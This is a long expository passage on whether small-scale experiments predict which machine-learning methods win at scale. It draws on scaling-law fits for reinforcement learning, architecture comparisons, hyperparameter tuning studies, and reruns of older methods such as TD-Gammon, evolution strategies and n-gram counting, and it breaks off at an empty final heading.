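One method may improve quickly and then level off while a slower one keeps going. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used one formula for both kinds:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- **R** is the score after training with compute C, such as the share of test problems the model solves.
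- **R₀** is the score at the start.
- **A** is the ceiling, the score that the method approaches as compute grows without limit.
- **C_mid** is the compute at which the method has made half of its possible gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose two methods both start with a score of 0.20 and have a B of 1. Method X has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway from its starting score to its ceiling after 1,000 processor-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 4,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours, X has made half of its possible gain of 0.30, so it scores 0.35. Y has made 1 / (1 + 4), or a fifth, of its possible gain of 0.45, so it scores 0.29.

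| Processor-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A researcher who stopped at 1,000 hours would choose X. The slopes would not help, because both scores are then rising by 0.007 to 0.008 per 100 hours. The first hint that Y is improving faster comes between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, when X gains 0.05 and Y gains 0.06. But X is still well ahead, and scores can vary enough between training runs to hide a difference of 0.01.

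If X disappoints at 16,000 hours, its supporters have little basis for blaming a lack of compute, because the ceiling leaves it only 0.02 to gain and ten times the compute would barely help. If Y had run out of money at 1,000 hours, though, its supporters could truthfully say that it needed more compute.

### Crossings in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues found crossings like this when they trained language models by reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters attempted mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers, rewarding right ones and penalizing wrong ones. The researchers scored the model by its average share of right answers on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

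A model learns from a batch of attempts before each change to its weights. Runs with small batches led early but then fell behind runs with larger ones. The order also reversed when runs differed in how long the model could reason. Runs that allowed about 32,000 tokens per attempt improved more slowly at first than runs that allowed 14,000, but they performed better by the end. The researchers had forecast the better final performance by fitting a curve to the first half of the training.

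Several other choices also raised the ceiling. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This matters because the program that writes the answers and the program that adjusts the weights round their numbers slightly differently, and training is very sensitive to the mismatch. Replacing DAPO, a popular formula for turning rewards into weight changes, with either of two newer formulas also raised the ceiling by a large margin. So did using a larger model.

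Other choices mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. For example, the researchers saved a lot of time by sending new weights to the answer-writing program as soon as they were ready, so that fewer processors sat idle. How they averaged errors over a batch and rescaled the rewards also mattered mainly for speed. In a short run, a choice that only adds speed looks the same as one that raises the ceiling, because both improve the score.

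The researchers' results don't fit this distinction neatly. They list the selection of training problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in one test, dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling. They also combined the best choices into a single recipe, ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached similar ceilings, including the one that went back to DAPO, which had done much worse in the earlier comparison. A choice that seems decisive in a weak recipe may therefore make little difference when the rest of the recipe is strong.

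Khatri and colleagues forecast a long run by fitting the curve to its earlier part, leaving out the very beginning, usually the first 1,500 GPU-hours. They would therefore have excluded the 1,000-hour scores in the example above. In this early period, scores climb quickly and almost in a straight line while the model goes through the problems for the first time, and less stable methods often stall for a while.

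In their largest run, they fitted the curve to scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained the model to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the forecast, levelling off near 0.65, where the fit had put the ceiling at 0.645. Including the first 1,500 hours would not have changed that forecast, because this run was stable from the start. The type of curve mattered much more. A power law, which Kaplan's group had used for loss, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same scores, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem.

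The forecast was accurate, but it covered only a doubling of compute and depended on a stable training method. The researchers' initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's answers grew so long that more than a tenth of them had to be cut off. A curve fitted to the earlier scores would not have predicted this breakdown.

This curve partly provides the public scaling law for RL that Patel found missing when he interviewed Amodei. But it describes one model trained on a fixed set of problems, so it can't show how much RL would improve larger models trained on a wider range of tasks.

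### Ten designs at several sizes

The ranking of network designs can also change with scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models, using ten designs and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another. The standard Transformer was not always the best, but it improved most reliably as it grew.

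One of its rivals was the Evolved Transformer, a design that an automated search had produced. The two swapped places on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

| Size | Standard Transformer: parameters | Score | Evolved Transformer: parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 56.9 | 19 million | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million | 65.3 | 79 million | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 million | 74.0 | 218 million | 70.5 |
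| Large | 738 million | 78.3 | 1.0 billion | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 2.2 billion | 78.3 |

The evidence for this crossing is weaker than it looks. The Evolved Transformer's early leads are less than one point, which could be chance, and at those sizes it had more parameters than the standard Transformer. On another test, which asks questions about a passage of text, the standard Transformer led at every size. The table is better evidence that a near tie between small models can become a clear gap between large ones.

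Performer, another of the ten designs, fell further behind the standard Transformer as it grew. A standard Transformer compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. Performer uses an approximation that needs only twice as much computation for the longer text. Tay and colleagues report that Performer's perplexity measure improved by only 2.7% from the base size to the large size, compared with 8.4% for the standard Transformer. These percentages seem to refer to the loss, and the rounded losses in their results give about 3.1% and 8.0%. By either set of figures, Performer improved less than half as much as the standard Transformer when the model became more than three times as large.

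Performer had a higher loss than the standard Transformer at every size, so their ranking did not change with scale. Researchers testing only tiny models would have chosen the better design, but they would not have seen how much less Performer gained from extra size. They might still have built a large Performer because it needs less compute.

To make the comparison fair, Tay and colleagues trained every design on the same data, for the same number of steps and with the same procedure. But they took that procedure from an earlier Transformer project, so a design that needed different settings would have done badly even if it could have matched the Transformer with those settings.

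### An advantage that grew with compute

The Transformer may have looked less impressive with little compute than it turned out to be with a lot. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from published results that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 22,000-fold saving in total. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the separate improvements behind this total.

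Researchers trained small Transformers with and without some of the best-known improvements, such as newer optimizers and activation functions. Most of these improvements cut compute by less than half. Their combined saving over an older type of network was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the individual results. Most of the improvements made since 2017 seemed to help small and large models about equally, so a small experiment should be a fairly good guide to their value.

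The exception was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, or long short-term memory network. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much more compute an LSTM needed to reach the same loss as a modern Transformer:

| Loss target | Roughly equivalent to choosing among | Extra compute the LSTM needed |
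|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 200 equally likely tokens | 7.9 times |
| 4.4 | 80 equally likely tokens | 29 times |
| Level reached with 2017 compute | – | 77 times (extrapolated) |

The advantage grows because the two curves have different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues took the irreducible loss, the E in Hoffmann's formula, to be 1.9. According to their fits, ten times the compute cuts the rest of a Transformer's loss by about 19% and the rest of an LSTM's by about 14%. That difference is easy to overlook over one tenfold increase, but it compounds with each further one. The figure of 77 is plausible because Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the gain from this switch at about 60.

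The models were tiny, though, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and even at the harder target loss a model writes very poor text. The LSTMs had a single layer. The researchers tried two layers and got worse results at every size, but that may not hold for much larger networks. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and admitted that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope.

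Those uncertainties grow quickly in a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fits to the compute of 2023, which by the usual estimate (6 × parameters × training tokens) is tens of thousands of times more than their largest run used. At that scale, they accounted for a total compute saving of 3,360 times, most of it from the switch to Transformers. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, while keeping the measured losses at the small end, moved the total to between 485 and 35,860 times.

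A small test would have correctly chosen the Transformer, because an eightfold saving is already a good reason to change methods. Gundlach and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that some methods may do worse than their rivals at small scale but better at large scale, though they did not find one. If such methods exist, researchers with little compute would have good reason to reject them but would be wrong to do so. That would repeat what Moravec said had happened on the slow machines of the 1970s.

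### How tuning can hide the answer

Before training a network, a researcher has to choose settings called hyperparameters. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. If it is too low, the network learns slowly, and if it is too high, the training may never settle. A poor choice can make a good method look bad, so a comparison of two methods may only show which one was tuned better.

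Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that this explains much of the distrust of small models. They cite a survey by Margaret Li and colleagues, which had found scaling laws unreliable when researchers based them on models with 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie's group fitted a law to models with only 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked its forecasts on models with up to 268 million. They repeated the fit with different amounts of tuning at each size:

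| Settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Still too much noise for a reliable estimate |
| 64 | A clear law, but imprecise forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Good settings were much rarer for small models than for large ones. Among 4-million-parameter models with randomly chosen settings, only 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% of 134-million-parameter models. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. If the researcher finds good settings only for the larger model, some of the improvement that seems to come from size is due to better tuning.

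Other details of the procedure mattered less. For example, it made little difference whether the researchers counted the parameters in the network's input and output layers, which people had argued about for years. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%. Hoffmann's group had blamed this step for part of Kaplan's mistake. But even without it, the researchers could see a rough law as long as they tuned thoroughly.

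This is a good answer to the claim that small models can't predict anything, and also a reason to be careful with the earlier comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues searched carefully for the best learning rate for each design and size but kept most other settings fixed. Tay and colleagues used one procedure for all ten designs. Some of the differences they found may therefore come from settings that suited one design better than another, though nobody can tell how much without repeating the experiments.

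Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each training run takes little compute. When parameters and data grow in proportion, training compute rises with the square of the model's size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. The smallest models trained in under an hour on a single GPU.

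### Why long forecasts stay unreliable

Even with good tuning, Lourie and colleagues could forecast reliably over only about one order of magnitude in model size. When they fitted separate laws to different samples of their runs, the predictions were similar near the data but diverged at larger sizes. The laws differed mostly in their estimates of the irreducible loss, which can't be determined from small models because their losses are too far above it.

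Suppose a method has a loss of 3.0 on one budget and 2.5 on a budget ten times as large. If 1.5 of the loss is irreducible, the rest has fallen by a third, from 1.5 to 1.0. If 2.0 is irreducible, the rest has halved, from 1.0 to 0.5. If the rest keeps shrinking by the same fraction, the forecasts after one more tenfold increase are similar, at 2.17 and 2.25, but after three they are 1.80 and 2.06. A researcher comparing this method with a rival that will reach 1.90 at that budget would pick a different winner depending on which irreducible loss they assumed. Measurements on more budgets would narrow the range, but small errors in them would still change the forecast for the largest budget a lot.

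Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem with the question of where to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them from becoming too large or too small. The original 2017 design applied them after adding each block's output to its input (post-norm). A year later, other researchers moved them to the start of each block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. An influential 2019 study found pre-norm preferable in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data. Most researchers accepted pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

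Lourie's group trained both designs, pre-norm and post-norm, with 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to each design, and checked the laws on models with 134 million parameters. They tried 128 settings for pre-norm at each size and about four times as many for post-norm at the two smaller sizes, but post-norm was still harder to tune. Pre-norm also improved faster over the whole range they tested.

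Beyond that range, pre-norm stayed ahead if both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each was allowed its own value. A good argument for using the same value is that irreducible loss is supposed to measure how unpredictable the text is, which doesn't depend on where the normalization layers go. But a design might also have a limit of its own that more parameters and data can't remove, and then the two values would differ.

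The researchers recommended pre-norm because it was easier to tune and performed better in the range they measured. That is reasonable, but they already knew that the field had settled on pre-norm. Someone with the same curves in 2018 could reasonably have argued for post-norm at very large scale.

Their method is also limited to changes to the network while the training data stay the same. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal, but if the data change, a lower loss may no longer mean a better model.

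### What an early result has to include

Comparing two methods at a single size gives only weak evidence about which to scale up, even if the gap is large. In the example at the start, X had its biggest lead at about the point where a researcher would have learned least about the ceilings. Scores at several well-separated amounts of compute are far more useful, particularly if one method's scores are visibly flattening. Researchers also need to repeat runs. When Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treated differences under 0.02 as too small to count.

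The researchers should also say how they tuned each method. Trying the same number of settings for each favours the method that is easier to tune, as pre-norm was. It would be better to search until further settings stop improving the result. It would also help to report how long that took, because a method that only experts can tune is less useful even if its final results are slightly better.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks that test whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods. They did not have the resources to run every task at full scale, and they note that methods often help small models but not large ones. They therefore accepted a smaller version of a task only if it ranked existing methods in the same order as the published results. This check takes few resources and rules out many bad tests, but it is less reassuring about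 a truly new method, which may respond to scale differently from all the methods used in the check.

Finally, the result should come with a forecast for a larger run. A forecast for two or ten times the compute is worth taking seriously if earlier forecasts were accurate, but at a million times the compute, it mostly reflects what the forecaster assumed about the limit of the method's performance.

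These comparisons are all between variants of neural networks. LSTMs and Transformers differ a good deal, but researchers train both to predict the next token, so they can plot both losses on one graph. They can't do that with the approaches that compete as routes to general intelligence. Cyc gave no probabilities for the next token, and LeCun's networks predict summaries of a scene, so the networks' errors are in different units from a language model's. Researchers could instead give each system the same practical task and plot its success against compute, but the curves might cross at different amounts of compute for folding laundry and proving theorems, and not cross at all for learning a new language.

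## What happened when old methods were run again with more resources

In 1989 a researcher could only guess how well a method would work with a thousand times the compute. That much compute is now cheap, so people can rerun old methods and find out. These reruns are the closest thing to an experiment on whether a project failed for lack of resources.

A clean re-run would keep the old program, its settings and its test, and increase one resource. It would also give rival methods the same increase, because a faster computer may help them just as much. Few re-runs meet these conditions. People lose old code and data. Settings that suited a small machine are often wrong for a large one, so someone has to choose new ones, with decades of hindsight about what works. Some programs cannot use extra compute because they already finished their calculations on the old machine.

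### Handwritten digits

By 2010 most researchers who worked on reading handwritten digits had moved from plain neural networks to more complicated methods. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain networks had failed or only needed more training time. They used ordinary backpropagation to train networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. It misread 0.35% of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, the standard dataset. The lowest earlier error rate from any method was 0.39%, and a plain network with one hidden layer had reached 0.70% in 2003.

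A graphics processor made this possible by running the training calculations 40 times faster than the computer's ordinary processor. The best network still took 114.5 hours to train. On the ordinary processor it would have taken about six months. A processor of the late 1990s was at least 20 times slower again and would have taken about ten years, so researchers of that time could not have done the experiment.

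The lead over the previous record was only four digits in 10,000, which could be chance, but halving the error of the 2003 plain network is a clear improvement. The group's own runs were also a fairly clean test of size, because they used the same training method and the same kind of data. A network with 1.34 million weights had an error of 0.49%, and one with 12.11 million had an error of 0.35%. Shape mattered too, since a network with 8.86 million weights in nine equal layers only reached 0.44%.

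More resources explain only part of the result, because the researchers also used knowledge about handwriting to vary the training data. Before each pass through the 60,000 training images, a program rotated, stretched and warped them slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The most useful kind of warping, which imitates the small uncontrolled movements of a hand, dates from 2003. The researchers rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike.

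*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) cut the error to 0.31% by combining several plain networks. In 2012 the same group trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and reached 0.23%. Plain networks had improved on the older results of competing methods, but convolutional networks were more accurate once they were trained on the same hardware.

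In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, rebuilt the small convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read digits from postcodes. He wanted to see how much modern methods could improve it without making it larger. The network had 9,760 parameters. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on his laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the old size and used the same number of images as the original, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 in the 1989 report.

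He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next:

| Version | Digits misread | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network as rebuilt | 82 | 4.09% |
| Newer measure of error during training | 87 | 4.38% |
| Newer optimizer | 72 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel, with more passes | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a newer non-linearity, with more passes | 32 | 1.59% |

The newer techniques removed about 60% of the errors. They would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve, but the finished network would have classified each digit as fast as before. In a separate test, Karpathy kept the 1989 techniques and raised the number of training images to 50,000, which cut the error to 2.74%. Using the newer techniques on the larger set cut it to 1.25%.

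Karpathy also trained the original network for more passes over its original images, which barely helped. Of his experiments, this one came closest to testing compute alone, and it suggests that a faster computer would have done little for the 1989 network unless its designers had changed something else. He expected that further large gains would need a bigger network. That network would have taken longer to read each digit, roughly ten times longer for ten times the arithmetic, and training it would have required a better computer than LeCun's group had.

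The two experiments started under different conditions, which is why their results seem to conflict on whether resources or techniques matter more. Cireşan's group had a large network and an almost endless supply of warped images, so it could make use of 40 times the speed. Karpathy's network was tiny and had already learned nearly everything it could from 7,291 images. He also knew which techniques to try because other people had spent 33 years finding them, often on faster machines.

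### From backgammon to Go

Backgammon provides a longer story, in which an early success failed to spread for two decades and then did. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the network looked at a position and estimated each side's chances. To choose a move, it scored every position it could reach and took the best. After each move it adjusted its weights by

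Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move *t*, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇Yₖ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at an earlier move *k*. The sum runs over all the moves so far. If the network estimates White's chance of winning at 60% and then at 70% one move later, it raises its estimate for the earlier position. It also raises its estimates for the positions before that, with the correction multiplied by λ for each step back. With λ at 0.7, the position three moves earlier gets about a third of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

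Tesauro's backgammon network began with random weights and played so badly that games could last thousands of moves. Given only the positions of the pieces, a version with 40 hidden units reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games against itself. It matched his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features he had designed by hand. He then gave those features to the self-taught network, and later added a short search and more training. Version 2.1 played 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie and lost by one point overall. Top players changed one of their standard opening moves after studying the program's analysis.

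TD-Gammon looked like a very good first step for reinforcement learning. Tesauro reported that larger networks with more training kept improving, and he mentioned encouraging early work on chess, Go and Othello. But he also listed reasons why backgammon might be unusually easy. Dice lead to a wide variety of positions, whereas a program that plays itself at chess may keep repeating a few kinds of game. Pieces mostly move forward, so even random play eventually ends and produces a result to learn from. A small change in a backgammon position usually makes a small change in the chances of winning. And a program that follows simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" already plays better than a typical beginner.

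By 1996 no comparable success had followed in other games. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, tested whether the learning method had even been necessary. They took a network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero, and used simple hill-climbing:

1. Add random noise to the weights to make a challenger.
2. Play a few pairs of games between the challenger and the current champion, with the same dice rolls for both games in a pair.
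3. If the challenger wins clearly, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best players won about 45%. They concluded that TD-Gammon succeeded because of the nature of backgammon itself, together with an opponent that improved at the same rate as the learner.

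Tesauro replied two years later in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), running his 1992 networks on the same test. The one with the same number of hidden units as Pollack and Blair's won 55.7%, and a larger one won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 40–45% and 56% corresponded to 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing, he got 41% at best, and the weights stayed so small that the hidden units had almost no effect. In the journal version of their work, *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair made the weaker claim that the success was not principally due to the learning method.

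Both sides were partly right. Tesauro's method learned things that hill-climbing did not, which accounts for the difference between a fair player and a very good one. But hill-climbing, which hardly anyone would have recommended for chess, still produced a fair backgammon player. Since such a crude method can do fairly well at backgammon, a better method's success there is weak evidence that it will work on harder games. Results in other games were consistent with this for about twenty years.

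Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo had first learned from human games. AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing itself, and beat the strongest existing program in each. At first sight this is Tesauro's idea with more compute, but much else had changed:

| | TD-Gammon, trained on the raw board | AlphaZero, playing chess |
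|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer of 40 units | About 40 layers, mostly convolutional |
| Training games | 200,000 | 44 million |
| Search during training | Looks at its own next move only | 800 simulated lines of play per move |
| What it learns from | Its next estimate and the final result | The final result and the moves its search preferred |
| Source of variety | Dice | Random noise that the designers added |

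The search was the biggest change. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves, the program explores where they lead, and the network evaluates the resulting positions. This usually finds a better move than the network suggested alone, so the network can learn from the search and then guide a better one, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind measured the value of search in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. In its ratings, the full program scored 5,185 and the network without search scored 3,055, a gap at which the weaker player would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. Even the network alone had the advantage of having learned from search during training, which TD-Gammon's network never had.

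AlphaZero also doesn't use Tesauro's formula. It trains its position estimates on the final result of the game rather than on the estimate one move later. AlphaZero therefore vindicates Tesauro's approach only if the approach is defined broadly, as a network that learns to judge positions by playing itself, rather than as temporal-difference learning in a small network. The broader definition has some support that predates AlphaZero. In 1995 Tesauro suggested that this kind of training could complement search in chess, and that games without dice would need an artificial source of variety. AlphaZero combines the training with search and has an artificial source of variety.

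So the recovery took both more resources and a changed method. The missing experiment is to run Tesauro's original program on AlphaZero's hardware, which would show how much of the gain remains without search or deep networks. People who doubted in 1996 that TD-Gammon would extend to other games were right about the program but too pessimistic about its central idea.

### Evolution strategies

Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing resembles evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s that also improve a program by random changes. A typical version makes *n* copies of a network, adds different random noise εᵢ to each copy's weights, and gives each copy a score Fᵢ for how well it does the task. It then updates the weights θ by

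θ ← θ + α × (1 / *n*σ) × Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where σ sets the amount of noise and α the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, currently 2.0, and σ is 0.1. One copy gets noise of +1, so its weight is 2.1, and it scores 7. The other gets −1, so its weight is 1.9, and it scores 5. The formula gives (7 − 5) / (2 × 0.1) = 10, which is the slope of the score at that point. If α is 0.01, the weight rises to 2.1. The method has found the direction of improvement without backpropagation.

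Training a model by randomly changing the weights in many copies and scoring each copy looks hopeless with a billion weights, because each copy gets only one score for a billion changes. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust every weight at once.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI revived the method in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using it to train networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. With 1,440 processors running in parallel, it taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari, an hour of training with evolution strategies used about as much computation as a standard reinforcement learning method had used in a day, and the results were better on 23 games and worse on 28. On most games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much game experience to match the reinforcement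 learning method.

Part of this came from a change that made many processors useful. Each processor knew which random numbers the others used, so they only had to exchange scores, and each could work out the new weights for itself. The researchers also found the method unreliable until they changed how some of the networks processed their inputs. Running the 1970s procedure on more processors would therefore have achieved less.

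People still assumed that evolution strategies would not work on much larger networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, using language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. By their account, earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for networks a thousandth of the size or smaller, but they needed only 30. Evolution strategies beat RL on all seven models. On one with 3 billion parameters, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10% to 60.5%, while the best RL run reached 32.5%.

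Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated part of this work using Qiu's code for evolution strategies and a different implementation of GRPO, the RL method it had beaten. The two groups had two models in common:

| Accuracy on Countdown | Qiu: RL (best) | Qiu: evolution | Abdi: RL | Abdi: evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
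| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

The biggest difference is in the RL columns. In the second study, RL did two and a half to four times as well as in the first on the same models and puzzle, and the advantage of evolution strategies disappeared. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation of GRPO, its settings or the scoring method could explain this. RL also scored higher in five of six further comparisons on mathematics problems, mostly by about three or four points. A revived method can therefore look better than it is because the method it was compared with did badly in one laboratory, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good RL settings for each model.

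The second study also measured whether models kept their older abilities, which the first had not. As a model went on learning Countdown by evolution strategies, its score on an older test of common sense fell by about 10% from its best level, while a model trained by RL kept its score. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as RL had. The researchers used only 30 copies of the model per round, and more copies might reduce the loss. They also used only one test of older abilities.

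All of these language models had already been pretrained by backpropagation, which probably explains why so few copies were enough. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a comparison of the two methods, credits Qiu's group with the idea that a pretrained model can improve at a new task by changing in relatively few independent directions, so random changes often help. Evolution strategies succeeded at a job that backpropagation had made easy. This is a real use for them, but it is weak evidence about whether they could have produced a language model in the first place.

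Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, came closer to testing that. They trained a small language model from random weights with up to 1,048,576 copies per round, over 700 times as many as in OpenAI's 2017 experiments. To make this practical, they generated the noise differently. Full random noise for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes a million random numbers. They instead multiplied a column of 1,000 random numbers by a row of 1,000, which fills the same grid using 2,000. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters.

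The shortcut reduces accuracy only slightly. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, the random error of an update grows with *mn* + 1 for a layer of *m* by *n* weights, and the form of noise that needs the least computation adds 2(*m* + *n* + 1). For the layer above, that adds 4,002 to 1,000,001, or 0.4%. The larger number is the original problem with evolution strategies, and only more copies or a task with few important directions can remove it, not better noise.

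Sarkar's group got a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where a byte is about one character of English. This was better than the 3.58 from a small Transformer trained by backpropagation. But the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the Transformer was trained with a basic form of gradient descent that developers rarely use for serious models. Both losses are also far above the roughly 2 bits per byte at which a network's sentences begin to make sense. With enough compute, evolution strategies did learn language from scratch, which many people would have doubted, but they needed so much that they are a poor choice for this job today.

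### Network designs and word counts

Convolutional networks did not fail, but around 2021 many researchers came to believe that Transformers would beat them at recognising images once both had enough data and compute. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a family of convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 275. The loss fell smoothly as compute increased. After further training on ImageNet, the best network classified 90.4% of images correctly, about the same as Transformers trained with comparable compute. The design was only two years old and included many improvements made since 1989, so the experiment tests the recent belief about Transformers rather than the original method. It is one of the cleanest tests of that belief available, because the researchers changed the amount of compute and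 left the design alone.

Plain networks did less well on photographs than on digits. In 2023, Gregor Bachmann and colleagues showed that with more data and compute, plain networks could reach 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, their networks reached 58% on a corrected set of labels, when the best networks of other designs scored around 90%. The researchers had also added newer features that make deep networks easier to train. Their budget was small by the standards of large companies, so the result doesn't show how much further plain networks could improve. But a plain network lacks a convolutional network's shared detectors, so it must learn separately what an ear looks like in each position, which takes far more examples.

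Word counting is a much older way to predict text. A program records how often each word follows a given sequence, then predicts the most frequent continuation. By 2007 Google was counting sequences of up to five words in two trillion words of text. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released Infini-gram, which extended the idea to five trillion tokens and to sequences of any length. It keeps the text in a sorted index, finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the text, and counts what followed it each time.

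Infini-gram predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time on human-written text, compared with 29% for a version using five-token sequences. Combining its predictions with those of neural language models also lowered the models' perplexity, sometimes by a lot. But when researchers used the combination to generate text, Infini-gram's predictions sometimes introduced irrelevant tokens that made the text digress.

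Larger collections are unlikely to fix this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those that five trillion tokens can contain, and each token added to the sequence multiplies the possibilities. When a sentence has no close match in the collection, the program can match only a short fragment of it, whereas a neural network can use what it learned from similar sentences. Counting over trillions of tokens, as much text as many language models are trained on, therefore did not produce a language model of the same kind.

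### A symbolic method

Re-runs of symbolic methods are harder to find. Cyc was in effect a continuous re-run. Its staff kept the same core idea for decades while computers improved, but it did not start to learn by itself. Geometry gives a more favourable case. In the late 1970s the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun developed a way to prove theorems by turning a figure into polynomial equations and using algebra to check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

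In 2024 DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic program, and tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry solved 25, and its developers reported that Wu's method solved 10. When Shiven Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method again, it solved 15. Combined with other existing symbolic methods, it solved 21, close to the average for a silver medallist. The combination ran on a laptop without a graphics processor and took at most five minutes per problem.

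The increase from 10 to 15 didn't require a large computer, so it came from running the old method more effectively. As with RL on Countdown, people testing a new method got a lower score from the alternative than people who were particularly interested in that alternative. The result shows that a symbolic method can be much better than its reputation, but it covers only one branch of mathematics, in which every problem can be written as equations. It is not evidence that symbolic programs would work in a kitchen or a law court.

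### Three outcomes and a missing group

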